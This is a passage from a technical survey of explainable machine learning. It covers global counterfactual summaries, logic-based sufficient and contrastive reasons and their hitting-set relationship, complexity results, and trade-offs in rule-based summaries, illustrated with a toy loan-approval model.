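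Valero-Leal and colleagues tested their maps on 300 groups from 15 datasets. The maps required changes about 30% larger than moving each person separately. They also tried searching for each person's new position individually while keeping the same limits on squeezing. Under the strictest limits, this search failed in about 35% of cases. Where it succeeded, it found smaller changes than the maps but took about 1,000 times as long.

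The main tests used logistic regression, which has a flat boundary, so they are weak evidence about more complicated classifiers. Some of the maps' changes also failed, especially when the maps distorted the group more, whereas moving each person separately guarantees a valid change for everyone in the group.

A map can also be hard to read. In one example, the map turns homes that a classifier labels "cheap" into ones it labels "expensive". A home's new latitude depends on its old latitude and longitude, and on how much distortion the user allows. To make such maps easier to follow, Valero-Leal and colleagues fitted a second model, a network diagram that shows which features affect which. The reader then has to study this diagram to understand the map.

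### Learning the groups and the changes together

GLANCE forms its clusters and generates its changes in separate stages. Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Perspectives*, learn both at once. For person n in group j, the changed input is

x′ₙ = xₙ + kₙdⱼ

The method adjusts the group memberships, the directions dⱼ and the step sizes kₙ together by gradient descent. It starts with as many directions as people. One penalty discourages splitting a person between groups, another reduces the number of groups, and a third discourages changed inputs that would be unusual among real examples with the desired label.

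The formula includes several other approaches as special cases. With one group and every step fixed at 1, it gives a single fixed change. With one group and steps that can vary, it gives the shared direction of GLOBE-CE. With one group per person, it gives ordinary individual counterexamples.

On a dataset of handwritten digits, this method flipped all of the predictions with one shared direction, while GLANCE flipped 30% and GLOBE-CE flipped none. On an easy artificial dataset, all three methods flipped at least 99%, but this method's changes were nearly twice as long as GLOBE-CE's (0.48 compared with 0.25), perhaps partly because it also aims for realistic results. The method uses gradient descent, which requires access to the classifier's internal calculations, so it doesn't work on a true black box.

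### What the CEL benchmark found

Each of these papers tests its own method against rivals that its authors set up. The *CEL* benchmark of July 2026 instead runs 14 methods on 18 datasets with the same data splits, classifiers and measures. Furman and colleagues found that GLOBE-CE and GLANCE had perfect or near-perfect validity as global methods, while AReS had only moderate success, with a validity of 0.17 on the income data. When AReS succeeded, its changes were shorter but involved more features.

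They also compared GLANCE on subgroups with T-CREx, which gives people a region to aim for. T-CREx produced closer and more realistic changes but rarely flipped the prediction, which fits the high failure rates Chatzis and colleagues found.

*CEL* describes AReS as seeking "a single universal fixed change", but an AReS summary can contain up to 20 rules for different subgroups. If the benchmark kept only one rule, the 0.17 result shows how badly one fixed change can do, but is weak evidence about a full AReS summary. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many rules AReS could return, how it divided numerical features into ranges and how long it ran. Still, Kavouras and colleagues found that Fast AReS flipped only 6% to 12% of rejections on the income data with four actions, so the method seems to perform poorly there with only a few rules.

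There is a similar problem with GLANCE. *CEL* groups it with GLOBE-CE as a method that varies the size of the step, but Kavouras and colleagues designed GLANCE to return fixed actions. The benchmark ran it with a single group. If that produced one fixed action, the action had to be large enough for people far from the boundary, which would explain why *CEL* found GLANCE's changes longer.

### What a direction leaves out

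"Earn more" is incomplete advice, but if the bank also states the £40,000 threshold, each applicant can subtract their own income to work out how much more they need. This no longer works if the direction combines several features, such as £2 less debt for every £1 more income. How far an applicant has to move in that direction may then depend on all their other features, and they can find out only by querying the classifier or asking someone who can.

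GLOBE-CE tries step after step until the prediction flips, so its 93% validity on HELOC means that some step within the permitted range works for 93% of rejected applicants. A reader who has only the direction can't find that step, and so can't match that rate. A fixed action is easier to test, because it either works for a given person or doesn't.

In a study by Kavouras and colleagues, 55 people, mostly PhD students and machine-learning researchers, ranked three kinds of summary. GLANCE with three actions scored 473 points, the default GLOBE-CE scored 277, and GLOBE-CE with only three actions scored 241. Participants preferred GLANCE even though the default GLOBE-CE helped more people with smaller changes. The default version counted every step length as a separate action, which gave 58 to 526 actions, so participants may have disliked the long lists more than the idea of a direction.

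A direction leaves out much less for categorical features. Each row of the German Credit chart gives the value to change to, so an applicant can follow the rules without knowing k.

An auditor may not need each person's step. GLOBE-CE can show how the steps are distributed, and the share of people whose decision flips at each average size of change. If two groups follow the same direction and one needs much longer steps, the auditor can see the difference. But the direction has to suit both groups. Suppose everyone in group A needs to earn £10,000 more and everyone in group B needs to owe £10,000 less. If the shared direction is "earn more", group A is approved after £10,000 and group B never is, although both groups are equally far from approval. To guard against this, *GLOBE-CE* suggests finding the best direction for each group separately and then testing it on the other group as well.

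## How are rules and counterexamples related in logic, and which are hard to compute?

Anchors looks for conditions that keep a prediction the same, while methods such as GLANCE look for changes that flip it. If a rule must hold for every possible input, rather than for 95% of a sample, the complete list of rules determines the complete list of counterexamples, and vice versa.

### Two kinds of reason for one prediction

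Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, gives the exact definitions. Suppose a classifier f gives an instance x the label f(x). A set of features S guarantees this label if

f(z) = f(x) for every input z that matches x on the features in S

A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees the label and contains no smaller set that also does. It is like an anchor with a precision of 1 over the whole input space and no unnecessary conditions.

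A set of features C can flip the label if

f(z) ≠ f(x) for some input z that matches x on all the features outside C

A contrastive reason is a set of features that can flip the label under at least one combination of new values, and that contains no smaller set that also can. It identifies only which features to change, whereas a counterexample also gives their new values.

In the loan model, the approved applicant has high income (I), low debt (D) and no guarantor (G). Fixing I and D guarantees approval, but fixing only one of them doesn't, so {I, D} is a sufficient reason, and it is the only one. Changing either income or debt alone leads to rejection, so the contrastive reasons are {I} and {D}.

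A sufficient reason can be shorter than the rule a model seems to use. Marques-Silva describes a decision tree for noughts and crosses in which the branch for one position tests five squares. Two of those squares are enough to guarantee the prediction, so a rule copied from the branch would have three unnecessary conditions.

### How each list determines the other

A hitting set for a list of sets shares at least one element with each of them. It is minimal if removing any element would make it miss one of the sets. The sufficient reasons for a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive reasons, and vice versa.

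To prove this, suppose first that S misses some contrastive reason C. Then C lies entirely outside S, so changing C can flip the label while S stays fixed, and S doesn't guarantee the label. Now suppose S hits every contrastive reason, so that none lies entirely outside S. Any change that flipped the label while S stayed fixed would have to include such a reason, so S guarantees the label. The sets that guarantee the label are therefore the same as the sets that hit every contrastive reason, and so are the minimal ones.

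The other direction works in the same way. Changing the features in a set C can flip the label exactly when the features outside C don't guarantee the label. That happens when the features outside C contain no sufficient reason, which means that C includes at least one feature from every sufficient reason.

The rejected applicant with low income, high debt and no guarantor is a better illustration because there are two reasons of each kind. This applicant could get approved by finding a guarantor or by changing both income and debt, so the contrastive reasons are {G} and {I, D}. A hitting set must contain G and either I or D, so the sufficient reasons are {G, I} and {G, D}. These match the model's two exact rejection rules, "no G and no I" and "no G and no D".

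*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derived this relationship from earlier work on contradictory statements. Suppose a model approves an applicant with high income, low debt and no guarantor. Stating those three features and also that the model rejects the applicant is then a contradiction. The sufficient reasons are the smallest groups of feature statements that contradict the rejection, and the contrastive reasons are the smallest groups whose removal ends the contradiction. Logicians already knew that each group of one kind is a minimal hitting set of the groups of the other kind. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) proves the same relationship for inputs with some values missing.

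A prediction can have far more sufficient reasons than contrastive reasons. If it has 20 contrastive reasons of two features each, with no overlap, a minimal hitting set picks one feature from each pair, which gives 2²⁰, or more than a million, sufficient reasons. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) found a similar imbalance in trees, where an algorithm can efficiently list all the contrastive reasons for an instance, but listing all the sufficient reasons is typically infeasible. The contrastive list stays manageable because each leaf with a different label contributes at most one candidate, which consists of the features on which the instance fails that leaf's tests.

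### Rules and counterexamples for a whole class

Before the result for single predictions, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) proved a similar one for whole classes in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. They define an explanation of a label as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the label for any input with those values. They use "counterexample" for a minimal set of values that guarantees a different label, though the word usually means one altered input.

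For the label "approve", the loan model has two explanations and two counterexamples:

| Explanations | Counterexamples |
|---|---|
| guarantor | no guarantor, low income |
| high income, low debt | no guarantor, high debt |

Every explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one feature. If some pair didn't, an applicant could match both, and the model would have to approve and reject the same person.

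A reader can also use the contradiction to derive one column from the other. A counterexample must contradict "guarantor", so it includes "no guarantor". It must also contradict "high income, low debt", so it includes low income or high debt. The two rejection rules are therefore "no guarantor, low income" and "no guarantor, high debt", and deriving them requires no further queries to the model. This works only if the list of approval rules is complete and exact, so a handful of anchors with 95% precision would not be enough.

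Ignatiev and colleagues use the relationship to find all the explanations of a label:

1. Propose the smallest set of values that contradicts every counterexample found so far.
2. Ask a solver whether this set guarantees the label. If it does, save it as an explanation.
3. If it doesn't, the solver returns an input with a different label. Remove values from that input for as long as the rest still guarantee its label, and save what remains as a counterexample.
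4. Repeat until there are no more sets to propose.

For "approve", the first proposal is the empty set. It does not guarantee approval, and the solver might return the applicant with low income, high debt and no guarantor. The income is unnecessary here, so the algorithm saves "no guarantor, high debt". It next proposes "guarantor", which is an explanation. Its next proposal, "low debt", fails and produces the other counterexample. The fourth proposal, "high income, low debt", contradicts both counterexamples and is an explanation, which completes the table.

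Ignatiev and colleagues demonstrated the relationship on neural networks that tell handwritten fives from sixes. For one image of a five, they let 20 pixels vary between black and white and kept the rest fixed. Making any one of the 20 black guaranteed the label "5", so there were 20 one-pixel explanations. The only counterexample was to make all 20 white. Because the other pixels were fixed, these results describe only this image, not the whole class.

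The algorithm needs a description of the classifier that a solver can reason about, so it doesn't work on a true black box. Steps 1, 2 and 3 each involve an NP-hard problem, and the lists can grow exponentially. Marques-Silva argues that such problems are often easier to solve in practice than their complexity suggests, because modern solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. He cites experiments on random forests in which exact explanations were faster to compute than heuristic ones. Solvers can also check whether an anchor holds for every input.

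In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) distinguish two meanings of "global". A statement such as "guarantor, so approve" is global because it holds for any input that meets its condition. An account of the whole classifier is global in a stronger sense. The hitting-set relationship doesn't extend to such an account, because a contrastive reason starts from one actual instance. Geibinger and colleagues therefore define separate problems for comparing whole classes. One is to find the shortest formula that is true of every member of one class and no member of the other. For the loan model, this is "a guarantor, or both high income and low debt". They prove that the general problem belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder than NP.

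### Sets of features that work for every input

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) use "global" differently in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*. A global sufficient reason is a set of features whose values in each input are enough to guarantee that input's label. A global contrastive reason is a set of features whose values can be changed to flip the label of every input.

In the loan model, the only global sufficient reason is {I, D, G}. Income, debt and guarantor each decide the outcome for some applicant, so a global sufficient reason must include all three. The minimal global contrastive reasons are {G, I} and {G, D}. Changing the guarantor and the income can produce either decision, whatever the applicant's debt. Changing only the guarantor does not change the decision for an applicant with high income and low debt, so {G} alone is not enough.

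A classifier has only one minimal global sufficient reason, which is the set of all features that can flip the label for some input when changed alone. Every global sufficient reason must include these features, and together they are enough to fix the label. If two inputs get different labels, changing one into the other one feature at a time must flip the label at some step, so the inputs differ on at least one feature in the set. For a real classifier, the set may contain nearly all the features, which makes it a poor summary.

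Bassan and colleagues compared how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient sets locally and globally. For linear models, the local problem is easy because one can fix the features that contribute most to the total until the remaining features can't change the prediction. The global problem is hard because even a feature with a tiny weight matters if some combination of the other features brings the total close enough to the threshold.

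For decision trees the order is reversed. The smallest local set is NP-hard to find, but the global set can be found in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size. To see whether income ever matters, an algorithm can look for two leaves with different labels whose conditions conflict only on income, so it has to compare pairs of leaves rather than every possible applicant. The global problem is also easier than the local one for neural networks.

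### Why averaging makes the search easier

Requiring certainty for every input leads to long explanations. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study a looser version in which a set of features only has to reach a probability threshold. The local version uses the probability that one instance's label stays the same, and the global version uses the average described earlier, which gave the guarantor feature a score of 13/16:

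v(S) = the average over x of the probability that f(z) = f(x), with z drawn from the inputs that match x on S

The local problem becomes much harder with a threshold below 1, because fixing another feature can lower the probability. For the approved applicant with high income and low debt, fixing "no guarantor" lowered the probability from 5/8 to 1/4.

This can defeat the obvious method of starting with all the features and removing them one at a time. Suppose a shop accepts a card payment if the card and the delivery address are both domestic or both foreign. Cards and addresses are each domestic 90% of the time, independently. Consider a payment accepted because both are foreign. With both features fixed, acceptance is certain. With only one fixed, the probability is 10%. With neither fixed, it is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. If the threshold is 80%, removing either feature drops the probability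 below it, so the method keeps both, even though fixing neither would meet the threshold.

The global average never falls when a set gains a feature. To see why, group together all the applicants who match on S. If a share p of a group gets approved, two random members get the same decision with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

An extra feature splits the group into smaller groups whose approval shares average to p. The formula gives a U-shaped curve, so its average over the smaller groups is at least as high as its value for the whole group. Among all loan applicants, p is 5/8 and the score is 17/32. Splitting them by guarantor gives two groups with scores of 1 and 5/8, which average to 13/16.

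Because the score is monotone, removing features one at a time finds a minimal set. Once no single feature can be removed without the score dropping below the threshold, no group can be removed either. With a threshold of 0.85 in the loan model, the search can remove debt or income, but not both, and ends with {G, I} or {G, D}. Both score 0.875, so the answer is no longer unique. Some classifiers have exponentially many minimal sets.

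Bassan and colleagues compare these problems and summarise earlier results. "Minimal" in the table means that no feature can be removed, which doesn't always give the fewest features.

| Task | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest features that guarantee one prediction | NP-hard | believed harder than NP |
| Fewest features that can flip one prediction | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Minimal set that keeps one prediction with a set probability | NP-hard, even with independent features | NP-hard, even for a fixed dataset |
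| Minimal set that reaches a set average over all inputs | polynomial if the features are independent | polynomial for a fixed dataset |

The two polynomial results in the last row need different assumptions. For a tree, an algorithm must be able to compute the average efficiently, which it can if the features are independent. For a neural network, the average must be over the rows of a fixed dataset. The result then holds for any classifier that predicts in polynomial time, because the algorithm only has to compare labels among matching rows.

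The dataset assumption is a serious limitation. If a dataset includes a customer number, each number matches only one row, so the formula for v(S) gives the customer number alone a score of 1, whatever the classifier does. Combinations of ordinary features can also single out most rows in a small dataset.

Finding the smallest set of features is harder than finding a minimal set, but the global version has useful approximations if the features are also independent. For contrastive reasons, each extra feature adds less as the set grows, so a greedy search finds a set whose size is within a factor of the smallest, and that factor grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rows. For sufficient reasons, each extra feature adds more as the set grows. In the loan model, income adds 1/32 to an empty set, 1/16 to {G} and 1/8 to {G, D}. The greedy guarantee is weaker here because a feature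 may add little until certain other features are in the set. For a single prediction, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP.

### Finding the best few features

Koriche and Bounia object that a dataset covers only a tiny part of a large input space. Twenty yes/no features have over a million combinations, and a dataset of 1,000 rows includes at most 0.1% of them. Koriche and Bounia instead assume that the features are independent and that every value has some chance of occurring. Their method looks for the set of at most k features with the highest average score, and only needs to query the classifier.

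It relies on splitting the classifier into separate pieces, each of which depends on a particular combination of features. If approval counts as +1 and rejection as −1, the loan model is

1/4 + 3/4·g + 1/4·(i + d + id − gi − gd − gid)

where g, i and d are +1 for a guarantor, high income and low debt, and −1 otherwise. The square of each coefficient is the energy of that piece, and the energies add up to 1. Koriche and Bounia prove that the score of a set K is

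1/2 + 1/2 × (the total energy of the pieces that use only features in K)

For {G}, these pieces are the constant and g, with energies of 1/16 and 9/16, so the score is 0.8125. Adding income brings in i and gi, each with an energy of 1/16, and raises the score to 0.875.

With d yes/no features there are 2ᵈ pieces, too many to compute one by one. The spectral explainer, as Koriche and Bounia call their method, finds the large ones in three steps:

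1. It goes through the features in order, splitting the pieces into those that use each feature and those that don't. It estimates the total energy of each branch by querying the classifier on pairs of inputs that share some of their values, and drops branches with too little energy. Since the energies add up to 1, only a limited number of branches can survive.
2. It discards features that contribute little energy to the pieces it has found.
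3. It tries every set of up to k of the remaining features and returns the one with the most energy.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the result scores within ε of the best possible set. The running time grows polynomially with the number of features but exponentially with k.

The tests used ε = 0.35, which is a weak guarantee because scores for two labels can only range from 0.5 to 1, but the actual results were much closer to the best possible. On nine real datasets with up to 20 features, the spectral method found the exact best set in 246 of 270 runs and was always within 0.004 of the best score. A greedy search that adds one feature at a time was only slightly less accurate, finding the best set in 211 runs and always scoring within 0.018 of the best. It was also much faster. With k = 5, it took a fraction of a second, while the spectral method took between 4 and 41 minutes on the five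 datasets reported in detail.

The difference is large when features matter only in combination. Koriche and Bounia built classifiers whose label depends on whether an even number of hidden features are "on". Knowing only some of those features reveals nothing about the label, so the greedy search has nothing to guide its choices. With two or more hidden features, the greedy search found the best set in 7 of 120 runs, while the spectral method found it every time.

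The independence assumption can also produce odd results. For a classifier trained on the COMPAS data about defendants, the best three features were whether a person is over 31, whether they have more than two prior offences, and whether their age category is "less than 25". Nobody is both over 31 and under 25, but the score includes such people because it treats the features as independent.

Even the best set of features tells a reader less than rules would. The set {G, I} shows that guarantor and income usually settle the decision, but not whether having a guarantor helps. A model that reversed every loan decision would give every set exactly the same score. To get rules, someone has to look up the decisions for each combination of values:

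| Guarantor | High income | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | always approve |
| yes | no | always approve |
| no | no | always reject |
| no | yes | approve half, reject half |

This gives two exact rules, "G, so approve" and "no G and no I, so reject", and leaves a quarter of applicants undecided. The score also differs from the accuracy of a reader's best guess. A reader who knows only whether an applicant has a guarantor can guess correctly 7/8 of the time. Learning the income as well raises the score from 0.8125 to 0.875 but doesn't improve the accuracy of the best guess.

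### Five kinds of counterfactual

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, start from properties that a counterfactual explanation might have and work out which of them are compatible. They arrive at five types. Necessary reasons are present values whose removal changes the label, while sufficient reasons here are values whose presence leads to a different label. (This is almost the opposite of a sufficient reason for the current prediction.)

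The table gives the shortest examples for a rejected applicant with high income, high debt and no guarantor:

| Type | Scope | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | class | values that every input with this label has | no guarantor |
| Sceptical necessary | one instance | present values that flip the label if all of them change, whatever replaces them | no guarantor; high debt |
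| Global sufficient | class | values that guarantee a different label for any input | guarantor; high income and low debt |
| Sceptical sufficient | one instance | new values that guarantee a different label for any input | guarantor |
| Credulous sufficient | one instance | new values that flip the label of this instance | guarantor; low debt |

"Low debt" is only a credulous reason because it works for this applicant but not for one with low income. Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods produce this type of reason, which is the weakest. They present global sufficient reasons as new, but when there are only two labels, the minimal ones are the same as the class-level counterexamples that Ignatiev and colleagues defined in 2019.

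No method can always give an answer, give the same non-empty answer to everyone with the same label, and include only values that are new to each person. In the loan model, for example, the approved applicants between them have every possible value of every feature, so no value is new to all of them. A summary that recommends changes may therefore have to divide a class into groups or include values that some people already have.

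Global necessary reasons are short, and one can replace a long list of specific changes, but they often don't exist. For example, rejected applicants all lack a guarantor, while approved applicants have no value in common.

For classifiers with yes/no features, written as logical formulas, Amgoud and Cooper prove that finding a reason is NP-hard for four of the five types. For the fifth, the sceptical sufficient type, one can reverse all of an applicant's values and check the label. If the label changes, the full set of reversed values is a valid reason. If it doesn't, no such reason exists, because any smaller set of new values would also match the reversed applicant. This method is quick, but it can return a reason that changes every feature.

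Amgoud and Cooper also prove that every credulous reason can be obtained by taking some global sufficient reason and removing the values the person already has. The applicant in the table already has a high income, so "high income and low debt" becomes "low debt". An applicant with low income and low debt would get "high income" from the same rule. A complete list of approval rules therefore contains every rejected applicant's options, although it doesn't show which option is easiest.

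## What does a summary give up when it is made shorter, more precise or broader?

A complete list of exact rules describes every decision a classifier makes, but for most classifiers it would be far too long to read. A shorter summary has to leave some inputs out or get some of them wrong. The loan model approves applicants who have a guarantor (G) or both high income (I) and low debt (D). Here are three possible summaries of it:

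| Summary | Rules | Conditions | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One rule:** G, so approve | 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| **Two broad rules:** G, so approve; no G, so reject | 2 | 2 | 100% | 87.5% |
| **Four exact rules** | 4 | 7 | 100% | 100% |

The single rule is the shortest and makes no errors, but it leaves out everyone without a guarantor. The two broad rules cover everyone with one more condition than the single rule, but they wrongly predict rejection for the applicant with high income, low debt and no guarantor. The four exact rules avoid both problems but need seven conditions. None of the three summaries beats another on every count, so the choice depends on what the reader needs.

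Some summaries are simply bad. The rules "I, so approve" and "no I, so reject" also use two conditions and cover everyone, but they are right for only 62.5% of applicants. A reader could do equally well by predicting approval for everyone, which uses no conditions.

An overall precision of 87.5% also doesn't show where the errors are. The rule "G, so approve" is never wrong, but "no G, so reject" is wrong for one in four of the applicants it covers. The summary is therefore less reliable for applicants without a guarantor than the overall figure suggests.

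When the greedy selection adds the exact rules one at a time, the first condition covers half the applicants, and the last two add only an eighth.

### How much a few rules can cover

On real classifiers, the first few rules sometimes cover much of the data and sometimes very little. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed only two anchors to cover 65% of the income data and 81% of the hospital data. In 2018, they needed ten to cover about half the rearrest data, where an average anchor covered 4.8%.

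These figures are not directly comparable. The 2016 figures describe the best pair of rules the method found, while 4.8% is the average for a single rule, and the data are different. In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues also trained their models on equal numbers of examples for each label, but the 2016 paper does not mention balancing the data.

Balancing matters because a common label makes broad, precise rules easier to find. If a classifier gives 75% of people the label "low income", a rule with no conditions is already right 75% of the time. If the labels are balanced, it is right only half the time. There is also a ceiling on coverage, because a rule can't be right about more inputs than have its label:

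coverage × precision ≤ share of inputs with the label

A rule with 95% precision can cover at most 79% of all people if 75% of people get the label it predicts, and at most 53% if half do.

Balancing can also push an existing rule below the required precision. Suppose "no education beyond high school, so low income" is right for 19 of every 20 people it covers, in data where 75% of people get that label. Balancing triples the weight of high-income people relative to the rest, so the ratio of right to wrong predictions drops from 19:1 to 19:3 and precision from 95% to 86%. To get back to 95%, the search has to add conditions, so the rule covers fewer people.

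The published examples fit this pattern. The education rule, an anchor from the 2016 paper, has a single condition. The 2018 anchors for the same income data include "never married, with no capital gain or loss, so low income" and "lives in the US, married and works more than 45 hours a week, so high income". This is weak evidence, though, because the examples are few and the classifiers differed.

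Raising the precision threshold usually makes anchors longer and narrower, as the earlier figures from *ReasonX* showed. But for the rules that *ReasonX* extracts from its own decision tree, average coverage rose with the threshold, because the method gave rules for fewer people at higher thresholds. Anyone comparing thresholds therefore needs to know how many inputs got no rule.

### Cost as a fourth quantity

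For rules that recommend changes, the length of the summary also affects how difficult the changes are. Suppose again that changing income or debt costs 1 and finding a guarantor costs 3. The loan model rejects three types of applicant:

| Summary | Rules | Types approved after the change | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone finds a guarantor | 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| One tailored rule for each type that needs only one change to income or debt | 2 | 2 of 3 | 1 |
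| One tailored rule for each type, using only income and debt | 3 | 3 of 3 | 4/3 |

The shortest summary saves the reader effort but gives applicants the hardest change to make, so an auditor and an applicant may want different summaries of the same model. The changes in the second summary are the easiest on average only because it leaves out the applicant with low income and high debt, who has to change both.

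Rawal and Lakkaraju found that the accuracy of AReS levelled off at about 10 to 15 rules on all three of their datasets. They argue that people can reason with that many rules, so keeping the summary readable did not reduce its accuracy. But accuracy can level off at a low value, as the 40% for the random forest on German Credit suggests.

### Which measures of effort predict reading time?

The numbers of rules and conditions are only proxies for a reader's effort. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested which kinds of complexity slow people down. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions.

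Participants read handwritten rules about the food or medicine that aliens need. The aliens were imaginary, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. For example, an alien that is calm, or grumpy on a rainy day, might want dairy or vegetables. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether changing one fact about the alien would make a recommendation right or wrong.

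The researchers varied the number of rules from 2 to 10 and the number of items in each rule's output from 2 to 5. In separate experiments, they varied how often the relevant conditions appeared and how many new concepts the rules used. A concept here is a combination of conditions that several rules share. These are the estimated effects on the time it took to answer correctly:

| Addition | Extra seconds, medicine | Extra seconds, food |
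|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Going from two rules to ten therefore added about 8 or 9 seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds. New concepts had a statistically significant effect in both settings, while repetition did not have one in either. Extra rules and output items had significant effects in only one setting, but the paper's text and regression table are inconsistent about which one.

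Participants took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules defined a concept once and then used its name than when the rules spelled it out each time. Suppose a summary of the loan model defines "sound finances" as high income and low debt. The rules become "guarantor, so approve", "sound finances, so approve" and "neither, so reject". This version has six conditions, including the definition, instead of seven, but the experiments suggest that people might take longer to use it.

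Complexity had no clear effect on errors. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any extra difficulty may have slowed them down instead. Errors did depend on the type of question. In the experiments on length, the odds of answering a "what if" question correctly were roughly a fifth to a quarter of the odds for a simple prediction. Readers who want to know what would flip a decision may therefore do better with a counterfactual rule than by working it out from ordinary rules, although the study did not test this.

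Lage and colleagues conclude that algorithms should limit new concepts and length more than repetition. They point out that researchers have often tried to reduce the overlap between rules, which they equate with reducing repetition. But overlapping rules can also give conflicting labels, so there may still be good reason to penalise overlap, even if it hardly affects reading time.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the length of an anchor, which has one label and a varying number of conditions. The researchers instead varied the number of items in a rule's output, because people had to read the whole output but could quickly scan the conditions for relevant words.

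Layout affects how much effort a summary takes to read without changing any of these counts. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a longer report on the same experiments, mentions that people seemed to find the rules easier to follow as a list than as paragraphs, and that colouring the conditions and outputs differently also helped. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues found in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) that people were faster, more accurate and more confident with decision tables than with trees or rules. The full table for the loan model has 24 feature values and the exact rules have only seven conditions, but some readers may still find the table easier.

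The best stand-in may also depend on the task. Lage's *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018) describes an algorithm that uses people's answers to choose among accurate models. The results suggested different stand-ins for different datasets.

People don't necessarily prefer shorter rules, so their preferences are a poor measure of effort. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) showed people pairs of rules, one short and one long, that covered similar numbers of examples. The rules were about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. Across nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 people, they found no evidence that people considered shorter rules more plausible. On two of the four topics, people favoured the longer rules.

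Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish a rule's plausibility (how readily people accept it) from its comprehensibility (how accurately they can apply it). Extra conditions can make a rule more convincing even if they make it slower to use. The researchers relate this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more likely than a less detailed one that must be true whenever the detailed one is.

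### Choosing rules by a reader's preferences

Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026), in *PREF-XAI*, try to learn what each reader prefers instead of using one measure for everyone. Their method explains one prediction at a time:

1. It collects if-then rules that match the classifier's label for every instance they cover in a dataset.
2. For the prediction in question, it finds all the rules that apply and asks the reader to rank a few of them.
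3. It finds weights that reproduce this ranking, then uses them to score all the rules that apply.

The score of a rule is

(sum of the weights of its features) + w₁ · support + w₂ · confirmation − w₃ · (number of conditions / number of features)

Support is the share of all instances that meet the rule's conditions and get its label. Confirmation is the share of instances with that label that meet the conditions, minus the share of instances without that label that meet them. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

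For example, two exact rules apply to a loan applicant with high income, low debt and a guarantor:

| Rule | Support | Confirmation | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, so approve | 1/2 | 4/5 | 1 |
| I and D, so approve | 1/4 | 2/5 | 2 |

The guarantor rule is better on all three measures. If a reader still ranks the other rule first, the method has to treat that ranking as evidence that they care about income and debt, and it gives those features enough weight to make up the difference.

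Many sets of weights can fit the same ranking. One version of the method picks the weights that separate the ranked rules most clearly, and another averages 10,000 random sets of weights that fit.

Greco and colleagues tested the method on two datasets about customers who leave a company and on the HELOC credit data, using simulated readers that each had random weights in the same formula. Both versions usually recovered most of a simulated reader's five favourite rules, including some the reader had not ranked. Longer rankings gave better results, and the researchers suggest 7 to 12 rules as a compromise. That is a lot of rules to study for an explanation of one prediction, since some whole summaries contain about as many.

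In an example with data on breast tumours, a simulated reader ranked 10 of the 15 rules listed. The method's ranking of all 15 differed from the reader's true ranking only in the order of three neighbouring pairs. (The paper gives a rank correlation of 0.41 for these two lists, but its own formula gives 0.94, so its other correlations may also be unreliable.) The weights were less accurate, so the method did not identify the reasons for the reader's choices. It gave support no weight, when the reader's true weight was 0.114, and gave confirmation a weight of 0.18, when the true weight was 0.003.

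The formula also tends to favour long rules, despite its penalty for length. With nine features, as in the tumour data, an extra condition adds that feature's whole weight to the score and subtracts only a ninth of the length weight. The longer rule therefore scores higher unless support or confirmation drops a lot. In the example, the three shortest rules came last in both rankings.

The tests don't show whether a weighted sum can describe real readers' preferences, or whether readers understand a classifier better when they see the rules they like. A reader who prefers rules about income will get more of them, and may not notice that the classifier also uses marital status. The method would also need changes before it could build a summary, because it scores each rule separately and could pick several that cover the same inputs.

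### Weights, limits or the whole curve

Someone still has to decide how much coverage, precision and effort matter relative to each other. One way is to combine them in a **weighted sum**. For the three summaries of the loan model, suppose each percentage point of applicants predicted correctly earns one point, each percentage point predicted wrongly loses one, and each condition costs p points:

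| Summary | Score |
|---|---|
| One rule | 50 − p |
| Two broad rules | 75 − 2p |
| Four exact rules | 100 − 7p |

The four exact rules score highest if p is below 5, the two broad rules if p is between 5 and 25, and the single rule if p is above 25. Few users could say in advance whether a condition is worth 4 points or 6, but that choice determines whether they get the four exact rules or the two broad ones. If errors count three times as much, the score for the two broad rules falls to 50 − 2p, so they are never the best choice.

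Choosing a summary by a weighted sum can also miss a good compromise. The exact summary with five conditions covers 87.5% of applicants, halfway between the exact summaries with three conditions (75%) and seven (100%). Whatever the penalty per condition, at least one of those two scores as well as it does, so it never has the single highest score. But it is the best choice for a reader who wants no errors and has time for only five conditions.

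**Hard limits** can express that request directly. Anchors sets a minimum precision and then seeks the widest coverage. Limits are easier to state than weights, but small differences near a limit can have large effects. A minimum overall precision of 90% excludes the two broad rules, while a minimum of 85% allows them. If the 85% minimum applies to each rule separately, they are excluded again, because "no G, so reject" has a precision of only 75%.

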